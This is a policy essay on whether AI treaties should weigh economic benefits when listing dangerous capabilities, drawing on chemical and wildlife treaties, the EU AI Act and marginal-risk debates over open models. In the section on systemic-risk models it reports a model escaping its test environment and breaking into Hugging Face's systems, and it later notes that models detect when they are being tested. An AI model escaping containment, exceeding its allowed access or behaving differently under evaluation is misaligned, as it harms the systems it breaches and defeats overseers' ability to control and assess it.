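# Should Economic Benefits Count When a Treaty Lists an AI Capability?

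## What listing an AI capability in a treaty would mean

Treaties on dangerous goods or endangered species often have two parts. The main text sets out general duties, and a separate list names the chemicals, narcotic drugs or animals to which those duties apply. Lawyers call this list an annex, an appendix or a schedule, depending on the treaty. *Listing* an item means adding it to the list, so that the treaty's controls begin to apply to it.

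A treaty on dangerous artificial intelligence could list capabilities, meaning things an AI system is able to do, such as helping to design a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Some dangerous capabilities also have large economic and scientific value. The treaty's drafters have to settle whether members should consider that value when deciding whether to list a capability and, if so, at which step. No AI treaty with a list of capabilities is in force, so most of the evidence on how such rules work comes from older treaties on chemicals, drugs and weapons.

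### How members keep a list up to date

States put items in lists because lists can be changed faster than a treaty's main text. An amendment to the main text generally binds a state only once that state has ratified it, often after a vote in its parliament, and some states take years to ratify or never do. Member states usually change a list at the *conference of the parties*, the regular meeting where they take decisions about the treaty. *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty* (Fitzmaurice, 2023) traces these conferences to the environmental treaties that followed a United Nations meeting in Stockholm in 1972. Most meet every year or every second year, and they can set up smaller bodies, for instance to give scientific advice.

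Many environmental treaties have an opt-out procedure for changes to their annexes. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE 2006) defined it as a procedure in which a change takes effect after a certain period for all members except those that have notified the treaty's depositary (the office that keeps its official records) that they cannot accept it. States have a formal right to refuse a change, but Fitzmaurice notes that they may come under considerable political pressure not to, and that lists of banned substances or protected species can be controversial even when an annex looks technical.

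A fast procedure is hard on governments with small administrations, because one that misses the deadline for opting out has accepted the change, whether or not it can carry it out. In 1986, Colombia told the International Maritime Organization that it could not afford to implement an amendment to a convention it had joined on pollution from ships. Opt-outs also leave members with different lists. For AI, that could be a serious gap, since a single state that opted out might go on offering a listed capability over the internet to users everywhere.

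The alternative is a change that binds every member. Fitzmaurice finds only one environmental treaty whose text gives a conference that power outright, the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer. Its members can adopt certain "adjustments" that bind all of them. A conference cannot easily claim this power if the treaty doesn't grant it. Fitzmaurice reports the legal scholar Gruszczynski's view that, under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, a general power to take decisions promoting the treaty's implementation does not let a majority impose new duties on the other members. For its list to work, an AI treaty's original text has to grant the power to change the list and state the legal effect of a change.

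### From a duty to report to a ban

The controls that follow from listing vary in strictness. Under the Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals, listing starts an exchange of information in which importing countries declare whether they will accept the chemical. Under the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants, listing can lead to a worldwide ban on production and use. CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, has different levels of control within one treaty. Appendix I gives the strictest protection and allows trade only under limited conditions, while Appendix II is less strict.

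The same item can fall under different controls depending on where it came from. CITES members treat an Appendix I animal bred in captivity for commercial purposes as an Appendix II animal. States interpreted those words so differently that the conference had to adopt a resolution defining them, with conditions on how the breeding stock was obtained and how that affected the species in the wild. An AI list would need similar definitions. If an entry covered a task that a model performs "without human help", members would have to agree on how much human involvement counts as help.

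At its mildest, listing an AI capability might require governments to tell one another when a developer on their territory has a model with that capability. Stricter versions could require the developer to guard the model against theft, or to offer the capability only to approved users. The strictest would ban anyone from building or running a model that has it. States have much more to lose from a ban than from a reporting duty, so a state that expects a ban has more reason to bring every economic argument it can find to the listing decision.

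### Hazard, risk and benefit

The *hazard* of a capability is the harm it could do if somebody misused it or it got out of control, however unlikely that is. *Risk* combines the hazard with the likelihood and scale of the harm. A model that can shut down a hospital's computers is hazardous even on a disconnected machine in a locked room, though the risk there is small. The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of European states concerned with human rights, used risk in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Under Article 1, members match their measures to the "severity and probability" of adverse impacts.

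*Benefit* means the economic, scientific or social value people get from a capability. *General-purpose AI* means models that can do many different tasks, so one model has both useful and dangerous abilities.

### Why a capability is harder to list than a chemical

One example of an AI capability is finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them without human help. Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider make a program do things its owner never intended. An attacker who finds such a flaw can use it to steal data or stop a service. If the software's maker finds it first, the maker can release a fix before anyone is harmed.

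The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a British announcement of 30 November, covers the use of AI in both attack and defence. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. His government had put another £500 million towards several purposes, including AI-powered cyber defences.

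Chemicals can also have both civilian and military uses, as with chlorine, which disinfects drinking water and has served as a poison gas. But an inspector can tell chlorine in a waterworks from chlorine in an artillery shell because they are in different places and containers. By contrast, a defender and an attacker looking for a software flaw do the same work until the defender reports it or the attacker uses it. Even exploiting a flaw has a legitimate purpose, because a working demonstration is often what convinces a software maker that the flaw is serious.

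A chemical has a formula, and a factory can stop making it while continuing to make other products. The ability to find software flaws is not separate in this way, because it is part of a model that also writes ordinary programs, translates letters and summarises research, and it relies on much the same understanding of code as ordinary programming. A developer can block requests for attacks or try to train the skill away. Each model has to be tested to find out whether its useful abilities remain intact, and stricter controls are more likely to damage some of them.

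Detecting an AI capability is also less certain than detecting a chemical in a sample. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that changing the prompts in a test can significantly alter how a system performs, and that nobody can anticipate every scenario in which AI could cause harm.

When a hospital's technicians use the capability to find and repair a flaw, they gain something and also make a successful attack less likely. The repair could therefore be classified as a benefit or as a reduction in risk. Under a listing test based only on harm, whether the repair counts may depend on which label is used.

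### Treaty texts and proposals in December 2026

The Council of Europe's convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but it does not yet bind anyone because it enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council member states, have ratified it. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. The European Union ratified the convention in May 2026 and is the only signatory to have done so. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (September 2026) gives the same count.

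The Council of Europe's convention on AI has no schedule of capabilities and no fast way to add one. Its conference of the parties can discuss amendments, but under Article 28 the Council's Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment and every party must then accept it, so a single state can block it. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Much of the world's work on software flaws probably falls under one of these exclusions.

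Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements, mostly built around computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to produce a model, and set two thresholds:

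| Size of training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The upper compute limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much compute, according to the estimates Scher and colleagues use. Existing models could stay in use, and one stated aim is to preserve access to current, safe applications. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities. A compute limit blocks useful and dangerous capabilities together, before anyone knows which ones a larger model would have, so nobody has to judge the value of any one capability. The agreement would also restrict research that advances toward superintelligence, because developers could otherwise use better algorithms to get around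 the limit.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes closer to describing how a listing treaty would work. Its conference of the parties would adopt and revise annexes on the recommendation of a fifteen-member executive council. The annexes it mentions deal with matters such as the definition of an AI chip. The head of the technical staff could change the compute thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council could also authorise exceptions by a two-thirds vote for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, if the head of the technical staff deemed them safe. Benefits count in this design only as grounds for an exception.

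Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed in early 2025 start from a compute threshold, ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Capabilities usually enter at a later stage, where several proposals make further development or release depend on tests of the model. These tests may cover dangerous capabilities such as cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition. This is a rough list of capabilities, but it does not specify what members must do about a model that has one of them. The campaign group PauseAI included expected capabilities in the threshold itself, while conceding that they are hard to predict and that such a threshold may be hard to enforce.

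The newest initiative comes from Britain, which will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would have four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should have confidence that AI is "built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors". The last guardrail covers both benefit and harm, but sets no priority between them for a capability that is useful to both medicine and bad actors. The announcement does not include a list of capabilities or a procedure for making one.

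### Where benefits could enter

A decision to control a capability passes through several stages, and economic or scientific value could count at any of five points.

1. *Nomination.* A member state or an expert body proposes a capability for the list. The rules might require the proposal to describe the capability's legitimate uses, or might let a screening committee turn it down because those uses are too valuable, before anyone has examined the harm.
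2. *Harm finding.* Experts or member states decide whether the capability is dangerous enough to list. Benefits could enter here as a counterweight. For the software example, the value of repaired flaws would go on the scale against the damage from attacks.
3. *Choice of control.* Members choose between, say, a reporting duty, access for approved users and a ban. Here the useful comparison is between measures, since a ban costs defenders far more than a reporting duty does.
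4. *Exemption.* The capability is on the list, but members permit a specified use of it, usually for a limited time. Operators of power grids might get leave to search their own systems for flaws.
5. *Review.* After some years members look again at the listing, the control or the exemptions. By then they may know what the control has cost, which at the earlier stages they could only estimate.

Drafters can open some of these points to benefits and close others, and three rules mark out the main choices.

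Under a *hazard-only test*, a capability qualifies for the list if it meets the harm criteria, regardless of benefits such as the money or knowledge it produces. The name is shorthand, because many treaties also take likelihood into account, and the test then covers risk. In the pure form of this rule, the treaty sets the controls in advance, and they apply to any listed capability without a new assessment of what each control would cost.

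Under a *balancing test*, members weigh a capability's benefits against its harms when deciding whether to list it. They might agree that autonomous flaw-finding is dangerous but leave it off the list because they judge that its value to defenders outweighs the danger. The treaty's controls on listed items, including any duty to report, would then not apply to it.

In a *sequential procedure*, members or their experts first decide whether the capability is harmful enough to need international control, without considering evidence about its value. They consider benefits afterwards, when they choose the controls. An industry that depends on the capability can then argue for a mild measure or an exemption, but it cannot use the same argument to reopen the finding of harm.

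## Writing the listing test: hazard alone, or hazard weighed against benefit

A drafter can turn a hazard-only test into a balancing test by adding one clause, such as "unless its benefits outweigh the harm". That clause gives every industry that uses the capability a reason to take part in the listing decision, and members need evidence of the capability's value before they can vote.

The European Union's AI Act contains a test of each kind. The Act binds the EU's member states, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can change parts of it without new legislation. One of those parts, Annex III, lists high-risk uses of AI, and the Commission must consider benefits when it adds a use. The Act also has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and the criteria for deciding which models those rules cover do not include benefits.

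### Arguments for judging harm alone

A hazard-only listing test lets governments record their agreement that a capability is dangerous before they decide what to do about it. Two governments may accept the same results showing that a model can break into hospital networks unaided, yet want different measures because only one of them has an industry that depends on the model. If the listing test counts benefits too, the government that wants mild treatment has a reason to dispute the results. A refusal to list also becomes hard to interpret, since nobody can tell whether members thought the capability was safe, or dangerous but valuable.

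This separation fails when listing triggers a fixed control. If the treaty bans everything on the list, voting that a capability is dangerous enough to list means voting to ban it. Members will then pursue their economic interests by demanding more tests or quarrelling over definitions. Facts alone also can't settle what counts as "dangerous enough". Most people would accept a low threshold for a duty to report and want a much higher one for a ban, so drafters can't set the threshold sensibly without knowing what listing will trigger.

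Another argument for the hazard-only test is that experts don't have to decide how many deaths a country should risk for faster growth. They can measure how well a model finds and exploits software flaws, but they have no special authority to make that choice, and voters haven't given them any.

The experts would still have to make other value judgments. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that AI safety involves taking positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Lena is criticizing AI developers, who don't have to disclose these choices as decisions, but a treaty's expert committee would face the same ones. An evaluator who stops after a week without a successful attack has accepted some chance that a second week would have produced one. Drafters can set a stopping rule in advance and have it apply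 to every capability, but lives have to be weighed against income anew each time, while the people who stand to gain lobby for a particular answer. The argument about mandate is a good reason to keep that trade away from the experts, but governments could still make it.

A capability may also benefit some people and harm others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that autonomous flaw-finding earns firms in five countries $10 billion a year, while attacks that use it cost hospitals, banks and households in a hundred other countries $4 billion. A balancing test that compares totals would keep the capability off the list. Economists call this a potential improvement, because the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. But a listing test doesn't require them to do so, and no world tax authority exists to collect the money.

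This is an objection to adding up totals, and members could instead look at gains and losses group by group. The European Union's Article 7, which governs additions to Annex III, partly does this. The Commission must consider whether harm would fall disproportionately on a particular group, and whether the people affected are in a vulnerable position relative to the organisation using the system. Controls also burden some groups more than others. A ban on flaw-finding would be hardest on a small hospital that can't afford human security staff, and that hospital may well be in one of the hundred countries that earned nothing from the capability.

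The risk of irreversible harm is also a reason to list a capability first and consider its benefits later. Members can meet again to remove a capability they listed by mistake, but if they wrongly leave one off and a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can copy them, and members can't recover the copies by listing the capability later.

The argument's strength depends on what counts as irreversible. Under Article 7, the Commission considers how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, but it may never treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Almost every harm that could put a use on Annex III falls into one of these categories, so the criterion rarely helps distinguish one use from another. Lost benefits can be irreversible too, as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives. Removing a use from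 a list may also be harder than adding one. The Commission can take a use off Annex III only if it no longer poses significant risks and its removal would not lower the overall level of protection. The argument is most convincing for harm so large that a society could not recover from it. Economists have built formal models of this case that weigh growth against catastrophe.

The last argument for a hazard-only test is that benefit figures are easier to inflate than hazard figures. A laboratory can give a model a deliberately weak network and count the machines it takes over, but it can't measure what the model will add to the economy over ten years. Any estimate of that benefit rests on assumptions about prices, adoption and rival technologies. The developer holds most of the data and gains from a high figure.

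But people can exaggerate harm too. A state may overstate the danger of a rival's leading product, and an established developer may welcome a listing that newcomers can't afford to comply with. Evidence of past harm can also be limited. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sorted 3,791 incidents from a database compiled mostly from media coverage, but avoided giving precise proportions because many of the summaries were so brief. Members therefore need to check claims of both harm and benefit, though projected benefits will usually be harder to check.

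### Arguments for weighing benefits

A listing can do harm before any control applies. Insurers may refuse cover, public bodies may stop buying, and young researchers may choose another field. The European Union's AI Act provides some evidence that rules can burden firms before they take effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states in its recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It attributes this to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. At the time, the duties for uses listed in Annex III had not yet begun to apply.

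The EU responded by postponing those duties from August 2026 to December 2027, without weighing the value of each use again. A treaty could likewise leave time between a listing and its controls, or start with a mild control. Neither would remove the stigma of being on the list. Part of that stigma is useful, since an insurer who charges more after a finding of danger is reacting to information, but the rest is a harm that a hazard-only test leaves out.

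Over-listing is a bigger problem for general-purpose AI. Translation helps fraudsters reach victims in new languages, and chemistry lessons can help a poisoner. If the test is only whether a capability could do serious harm, however unlikely, these and many other everyday abilities qualify. A list that long would do little to help governments decide which models to guard.

Members can shorten the list without knowing the economic value of translation. They can require a minimum likelihood and scale of harm, and they can consider *marginal risk*, the risk a capability adds to what people could already do without it. Fraudsters have had machine translation for years, so translation would probably drop off the list. The EU narrowed one of its own definitions by considering harm. AI that acts as a "safety component" can count as high-risk, and lawmakers worried that the old definition covered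 systems that posed no such risk. The 2026 amendment excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

Drafters can also write the entry to leave legitimate uses alone. The 2026 amendment added AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and those that produce child sexual abuse material, to the Act's list of prohibited practices. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. A developer breaks the rules by marketing a system intended to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks adequate safeguards. The bans do not forbid the underlying ability to make realistic images. Under the ban on child abuse material, police investigators and people testing a system's safeguards can rely on a defence where national law provides one.

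An entry on flaw-finding could similarly cover only models offered without safeguards against attacks on other people's systems, but it would work less well than the image rule. The image rule concerns a recognisable kind of output, although somebody may have to check for consent. Defenders and criminals want the same output from a flaw-finding model, and a thief who steals the model's weights can remove the safeguards. For such capabilities, narrow drafting reduces over-listing but may fail to cover the most worrying cases.

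Delay also leads to deaths and lost knowledge, and most of this harm is invisible. If a ban keeps a hospital from finding a security flaw and a criminal later exploits it, few people will blame the ban. An official who permits a disaster is easy to identify, but patients harmed by slower research can't know that it harmed them. A procedure that never considers benefits will therefore be biased towards control.

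That is a good reason to count benefits somewhere in the procedure, but a weaker reason to count them at the listing vote, because the delay comes from the control. A reporting duty might delay researchers by a few days, while a ban could end a whole line of work. Members can't estimate how many lives or discoveries would be lost until they know which control they are discussing. If the treaty attaches one fixed control to every listing, they do know, and they have good reason to discuss those losses before they vote.

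Finally, states may refuse to join a treaty that makes no allowance for their economic losses. Those with the most advanced models would lose the most, and a treaty without them would control very little. Governments would also find it difficult to persuade their parliaments to ratify such a treaty.

But a balancing test could also work against such a government. One reason to accept controls is that rivals accept them too. If benefits can keep a capability off the list, a rival can argue that its best product is too valuable to control, which makes the treaty less useful to everyone else. The government may prefer a strict listing test, combined with either some say over the controls or a right to opt out. Its negotiators would have to decide which protection their parliament would trust.

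### Whether benefits count, and when

Most of these arguments leave room for benefits somewhere in the procedure. They differ in what they imply for its design.

| Argument | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Danger and response are separate questions | When: after the harm finding |
| Experts have no mandate to trade lives against income | By whom: governments |
| Harm and gain fall on different people | Whose benefits count, and possibly whether any do |
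| Some harm is irreversible | Whether, if the harm is catastrophic; otherwise, how much weight benefits get |
| Benefit figures are easy to inflate | When and by whom: once there is a specific control, with independent checks |
| Listing has costs of its own | When: before the listing vote |
| A hazard-only test lists too much | How much harm a listing requires |
| Delay costs lives and knowledge | Whether: benefits must count at some step |
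| States will stay out | Whether: benefits must count at a step those states trust |

Two of the arguments for judging harm alone can also be used against counting benefits at any stage. One is that if people have a right not to be put in serious danger for somebody else's profit, the size of the profit is irrelevant, both when members vote on a listing and when they choose a control. Governments rarely apply this principle strictly. Subject to safety rules, they allow airliners to fly over houses and chemical plants to operate near towns without asking most of the people who live there. The principle is more persuasive when the danger is mass death and the people exposed have no vote in the country that creates it.

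The other argument is that money can't compensate a society that no longer exists, so a large enough harm might rule out any comparison with benefits. But almost any technology has some imaginable path to disaster, so drafters who want this exception would have to specify a minimum likelihood to keep it from covering nearly everything.

For capabilities below that level, the dispute is mostly about when to consider benefits, and the answer depends on how the treaty sets controls. If members choose the control separately for each listed capability, they can consider most benefits at that stage and would need to consider only the costs of the listing itself earlier. If the treaty fixes one control for everything on the list, the listing vote is the last general decision members make. Excluding benefits from that vote would mean members could consider them only through exemptions and later reviews.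 Before writing the listing test, drafters should therefore decide how members will choose controls.

### Benefit as one criterion among eleven: Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, and lists particular uses within each. The Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from uses already listed.

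Article 7(2) contains eleven criteria for judging the second condition. Most concern harm, such as how severe it could be, how many people it could affect, and whether a human can override the system. Point (j) is the "magnitude and likelihood of benefit" from using the system, for individuals, groups or society at large, including possible improvements in product safety. The article does not weight or rank the criteria.

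Point (j) is an odd fit because it concerns benefits, while the condition it helps to judge is about risk. Its wording covers benefits for society at large, so it is more natural to read it as including benefits that don't reduce risk. On that reading, a valuable use could stay off the list even though it is as dangerous as the uses already on it. A narrower reading would count only benefits that reduce risk, as when an AI system prevents accidents with a machine. The European Commission considers that it has some discretion in applying the criteria, so it could adopt either reading.

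Wide use can count both for and against listing a system. Under point (b), the Commission considers how widely people use a system or are likely to use it, presumably because more users means more people exposed to harm. Under point (j), a large number of users is also evidence of benefit. An AI tutor with ten million pupils would look both more dangerous and more beneficial than one with ten thousand, and Article 7 has no rule for weighing the danger against the benefit.

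A practical reason to consider benefits at the listing stage is that every use added to Annex III carries a standard set of duties. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, developers must have a risk management system, keep logs, ensure the quality of their data, provide for human oversight and register the system. The Commission does not choose a lighter set for an especially valuable use, so that value has to be considered at listing if it is to count. Benefits count for less when a use is removed. The Commission considers them when it judges whether the risk is still significant, but removal must also leave the overall level of protection intact, and benefits cannot satisfy that condition, however large they are.

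The European Commission has had little occasion to apply point (j). *Article 112* requires it to review Annex III once a year, and its first review, published in May 2026, proposed no additions. Many member states saw no need for any, partly because the duties did not yet apply. A public consultation drew 547 responses, and about a fifth of respondents suggested new uses, wider entries or new areas.

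The Commission judged these suggestions almost entirely on risk and on whether existing rules covered them. It found that in most cases AI for independent learning did not pose as great a risk as listed uses, and it knew of no incidents. It left out cameras that detect traffic offences because the consequences for drivers are usually milder than those of a criminal case. Most self-help chatbots did not fit any existing entry. The Commission did not discuss the possible benefits of any of these systems, and its summary of the main Article 7 criteria omits benefit.

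That could mean that a benefit criterion is easy to ignore when it has no weight and nobody is assigned to gather the evidence. A simpler possible explanation is that benefits would make a difference only for a use dangerous enough to list, and the Commission found none that it was ready to add. One review, carried out before the duties applied, isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The review touched on the misuse of software flaws when one member state suggested that the EU consider banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission replied that existing laws, including one on attacks against information systems, seemed to cover the risk, and it promised to keep monitoring it. It based this answer on existing law, not on the hazard or benefit of such systems. The ban would also have excluded most general-purpose models, because it applied only to systems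 intended for malware.

The European Union's July 2026 regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, does not change the wording of Article 7 or Annex III. The Commission keeps its power to add uses to the annex, and the European Parliament or the Council, which represents member governments, can block an addition by objecting within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission had not used this power when the regulation took effect. However, the regulation's new definition of a safety component may narrow Annex III in practice, because the annex's entry on critical infrastructure covers AI used as a safety component.

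### Capability and reach: models with systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

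Annex XIII contains the criteria for a designation. The text, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, begins with technical measures: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, and the computing power used. The European Union's *Recital 111* adds the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, among other things. The recital does not list benefit as a criterion.

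Here wide use counts only in favour of designation, on the reasoning that a fault in a model that thousands of businesses have built into their products will spread through all of them. Each new customer therefore makes designation a little more likely, and a developer can't avoid designation by pointing to its satisfied customers, as it could under a balancing test.

The procedure for contesting a classification also excludes economic arguments. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model's special characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks, but it cannot contest the classification on the basis of the model's value to medicine or industry. After a designation, the developer must wait six months before asking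 for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

This is not quite a hazard-only test, because the main route uses capability as a proxy for danger. *High-impact capabilities* are those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model able to break into hospital networks would be just as dangerous after a better one appeared, but it might no longer match the most advanced. The compute threshold and the Commission's power to designate may still cover it. A treaty that lists flaw-finding by name would do better to set a fixed level of performance and change it by vote.

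Developers have less reason to fight this test than they would if it led to a ban. A model in the class can stay on the market, but its developer has further duties to address large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Act's use of a test that ignores benefits is therefore only weak evidence that states would accept one in a treaty with stricter controls.

The 2026 amendment left Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII unchanged. The presumption based on compute applies without a decision by the European Commission. The Commission also has a separate power to designate models, but it is unconfirmed whether it has ever used it. Its announcement for 2 August, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), names no designated model, although Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published.

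The first confirmed enforcement step came later that month, when the Commission said it had sent developers formal requests for information about systemic risk. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, connects the requests with a series of incidents that summer. In one, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was unclear whether the AI Act's duties applied, because the model was still in internal testing and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market.

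A test that relies on market reach has a serious gap for flaw-finding, because it would give an unreleased model a low score even though a single copy with no customers can do the damage. A treaty's entry would need to apply as soon as tests reveal the capability, whether or not the developer plans to sell the model.

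## Measuring the hazard: marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The marginal risk of a capability is the risk when people have it minus the risk when they don't. Suppose experts think a cyberattack that kills thousands of people has a 2% chance each year if models that find software flaws are on the market, and a 1% chance if they aren't. The marginal risk is then one percentage point a year, and the 2% is the *absolute risk*. The world without the capability is the *baseline*. Experts who agree about what a model can do may still reach opposite findings because they chose different baselines.

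Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, points out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, which leaves little evidence for an absolute figure. A comparison needs less evidence. For example, an evaluator can give two groups of beginners the same practice network to attack, let only one group use the model, and compare how many in each group succeed, without knowing how many real attacks will follow.

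Both terms in the subtraction measure harm, so marginal risk does not weigh harm against benefit. A model that earns its developer $10 billion a year has the same marginal risk as one that earns nothing if both lead to the same attacks. Defensive uses do count, because repairing flaws reduces the number of successful attacks. If criminals use a model to carry out thirty more successful attacks a year and defenders use it to prevent ten, the net increase is twenty attacks a year.

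This lets drafters classify the hospital technician's repair. Any attacks it prevents count in the harm finding. The money the hospital saves on security staff is a benefit, which a sequential procedure considers only after that finding. Developers will be tempted to describe every commercial use as defence, so the rules should require the same quality of evidence for attacks prevented as for attacks caused.

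### The 2024 debate over open models

AI researchers took up marginal risk during a dispute over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess what such a release adds to the danger. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises their six steps:

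1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the risk that the release would add.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added beyond that of older technologies. They also found that researchers disagreed partly because their studies covered different steps and made different assumptions. For example, one study might show that a model gives dangerous instructions, while another shows that the same instructions are in a library.

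The US government adopted the idea in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) said that the risks of open-weight models should be understood as those they pose beyond existing technologies, including closed models. NTIA examined two dangers to public safety, and described one of them as automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, the running example here. In its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it advised the government not to restrict open-weight models, but to monitor them and build the capacity to respond.

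A lack of evidence of marginal risk is not evidence that the risk is low, so a treaty needs a rule about who must prove it. If the state that nominates a capability must prove how much risk it adds, an unstudied capability stays off the list, and developers have little reason to pay for studies. If the developer must prove that its model adds no risk, almost every capability will be listed. The problem has persisted since the 2024 debate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, finds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

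### How the baseline changes the finding

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, the model from the opening example is the tenth flaw-finding model to reach the market. With all ten available, the annual risk is 2%. The treaty lists anything with a marginal risk above 0.2 percentage points.

| Baseline | Annual risk in that world | Marginal risk, in percentage points | Above the threshold? |
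|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 1.0 | Yes |
| Open-weight models only | 1.5% | 0.5 | Yes |
| All AI already released | 1.9% | 0.1 | No |
| AI already released, plus what rivals will soon release | 2.0% | 0 | No |

The **no-AI** baseline is usually a date in practice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks a category of capability only if, among other criteria, the harm is "net new". This means that people could not cause it at the same scale, by the same kind of attacker or at the same cost, using tools such as those available in 2021 and no frontier AI. Skilled people were finding and exploiting software flaws long before 2021, so without the words about scale and cost, a developer could argue that flaw-finding, the running example, is not new.

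Fixing the baseline at one date keeps the finding stable, but the baseline can become unrealistic. Attackers in 2026 aren't limited to the tools of 2021, and they still wouldn't be if one model were taken away.

**AI already released** is a more realistic baseline, but it makes the finding depend on who releases first. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI had not placed any earlier model at that level. If a rival released an equally skilled model the following month, its marginal risk against this baseline could be close to zero. A treaty that tested models this way might list Astra and exempt the rival's model.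 Developers could also raise the baseline before the vote by rushing out a release while members were still deliberating.

"Released" is ambiguous, because a closed model that refuses most requests for help with attacks, or offers its strongest abilities only to vetted customers, doesn't give criminals access to everything it can do. Evaluators should include in the baseline only what an attacker could realistically obtain, which requires testing other companies' safeguards as well as their models.

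A baseline of open-weight models shows roughly what capabilities attackers would keep whatever the treaty does, because members can't recall published weights. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. If the gap for flaw-finding were six months, controls on closed models alone would delay attackers by about that long. That delay could still be valuable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the brief period in which advances in AI can give defenders an advantage the "defender's window", and urges governments to help defenders repair weaknesses before offensive capabilities spread.

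A gap on general tests may differ from the gap for one capability, though. A developer may have trained an open model especially hard on code, or removed material about attacks. A test on release day also doesn't settle how much harm will follow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical if users could get past the safeguards, and later training by users could weaken those safeguards further. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Members would need to test open models with the modifications attackers would make, and repeat the tests after release.

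Developers of open and closed models can also use each other's models as the baseline. The open developer points to closed models that already have the capability, and the closed developer points to open models that attackers can already download, so each may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Both can be right, even though attackers would be much worse off if neither model existed.

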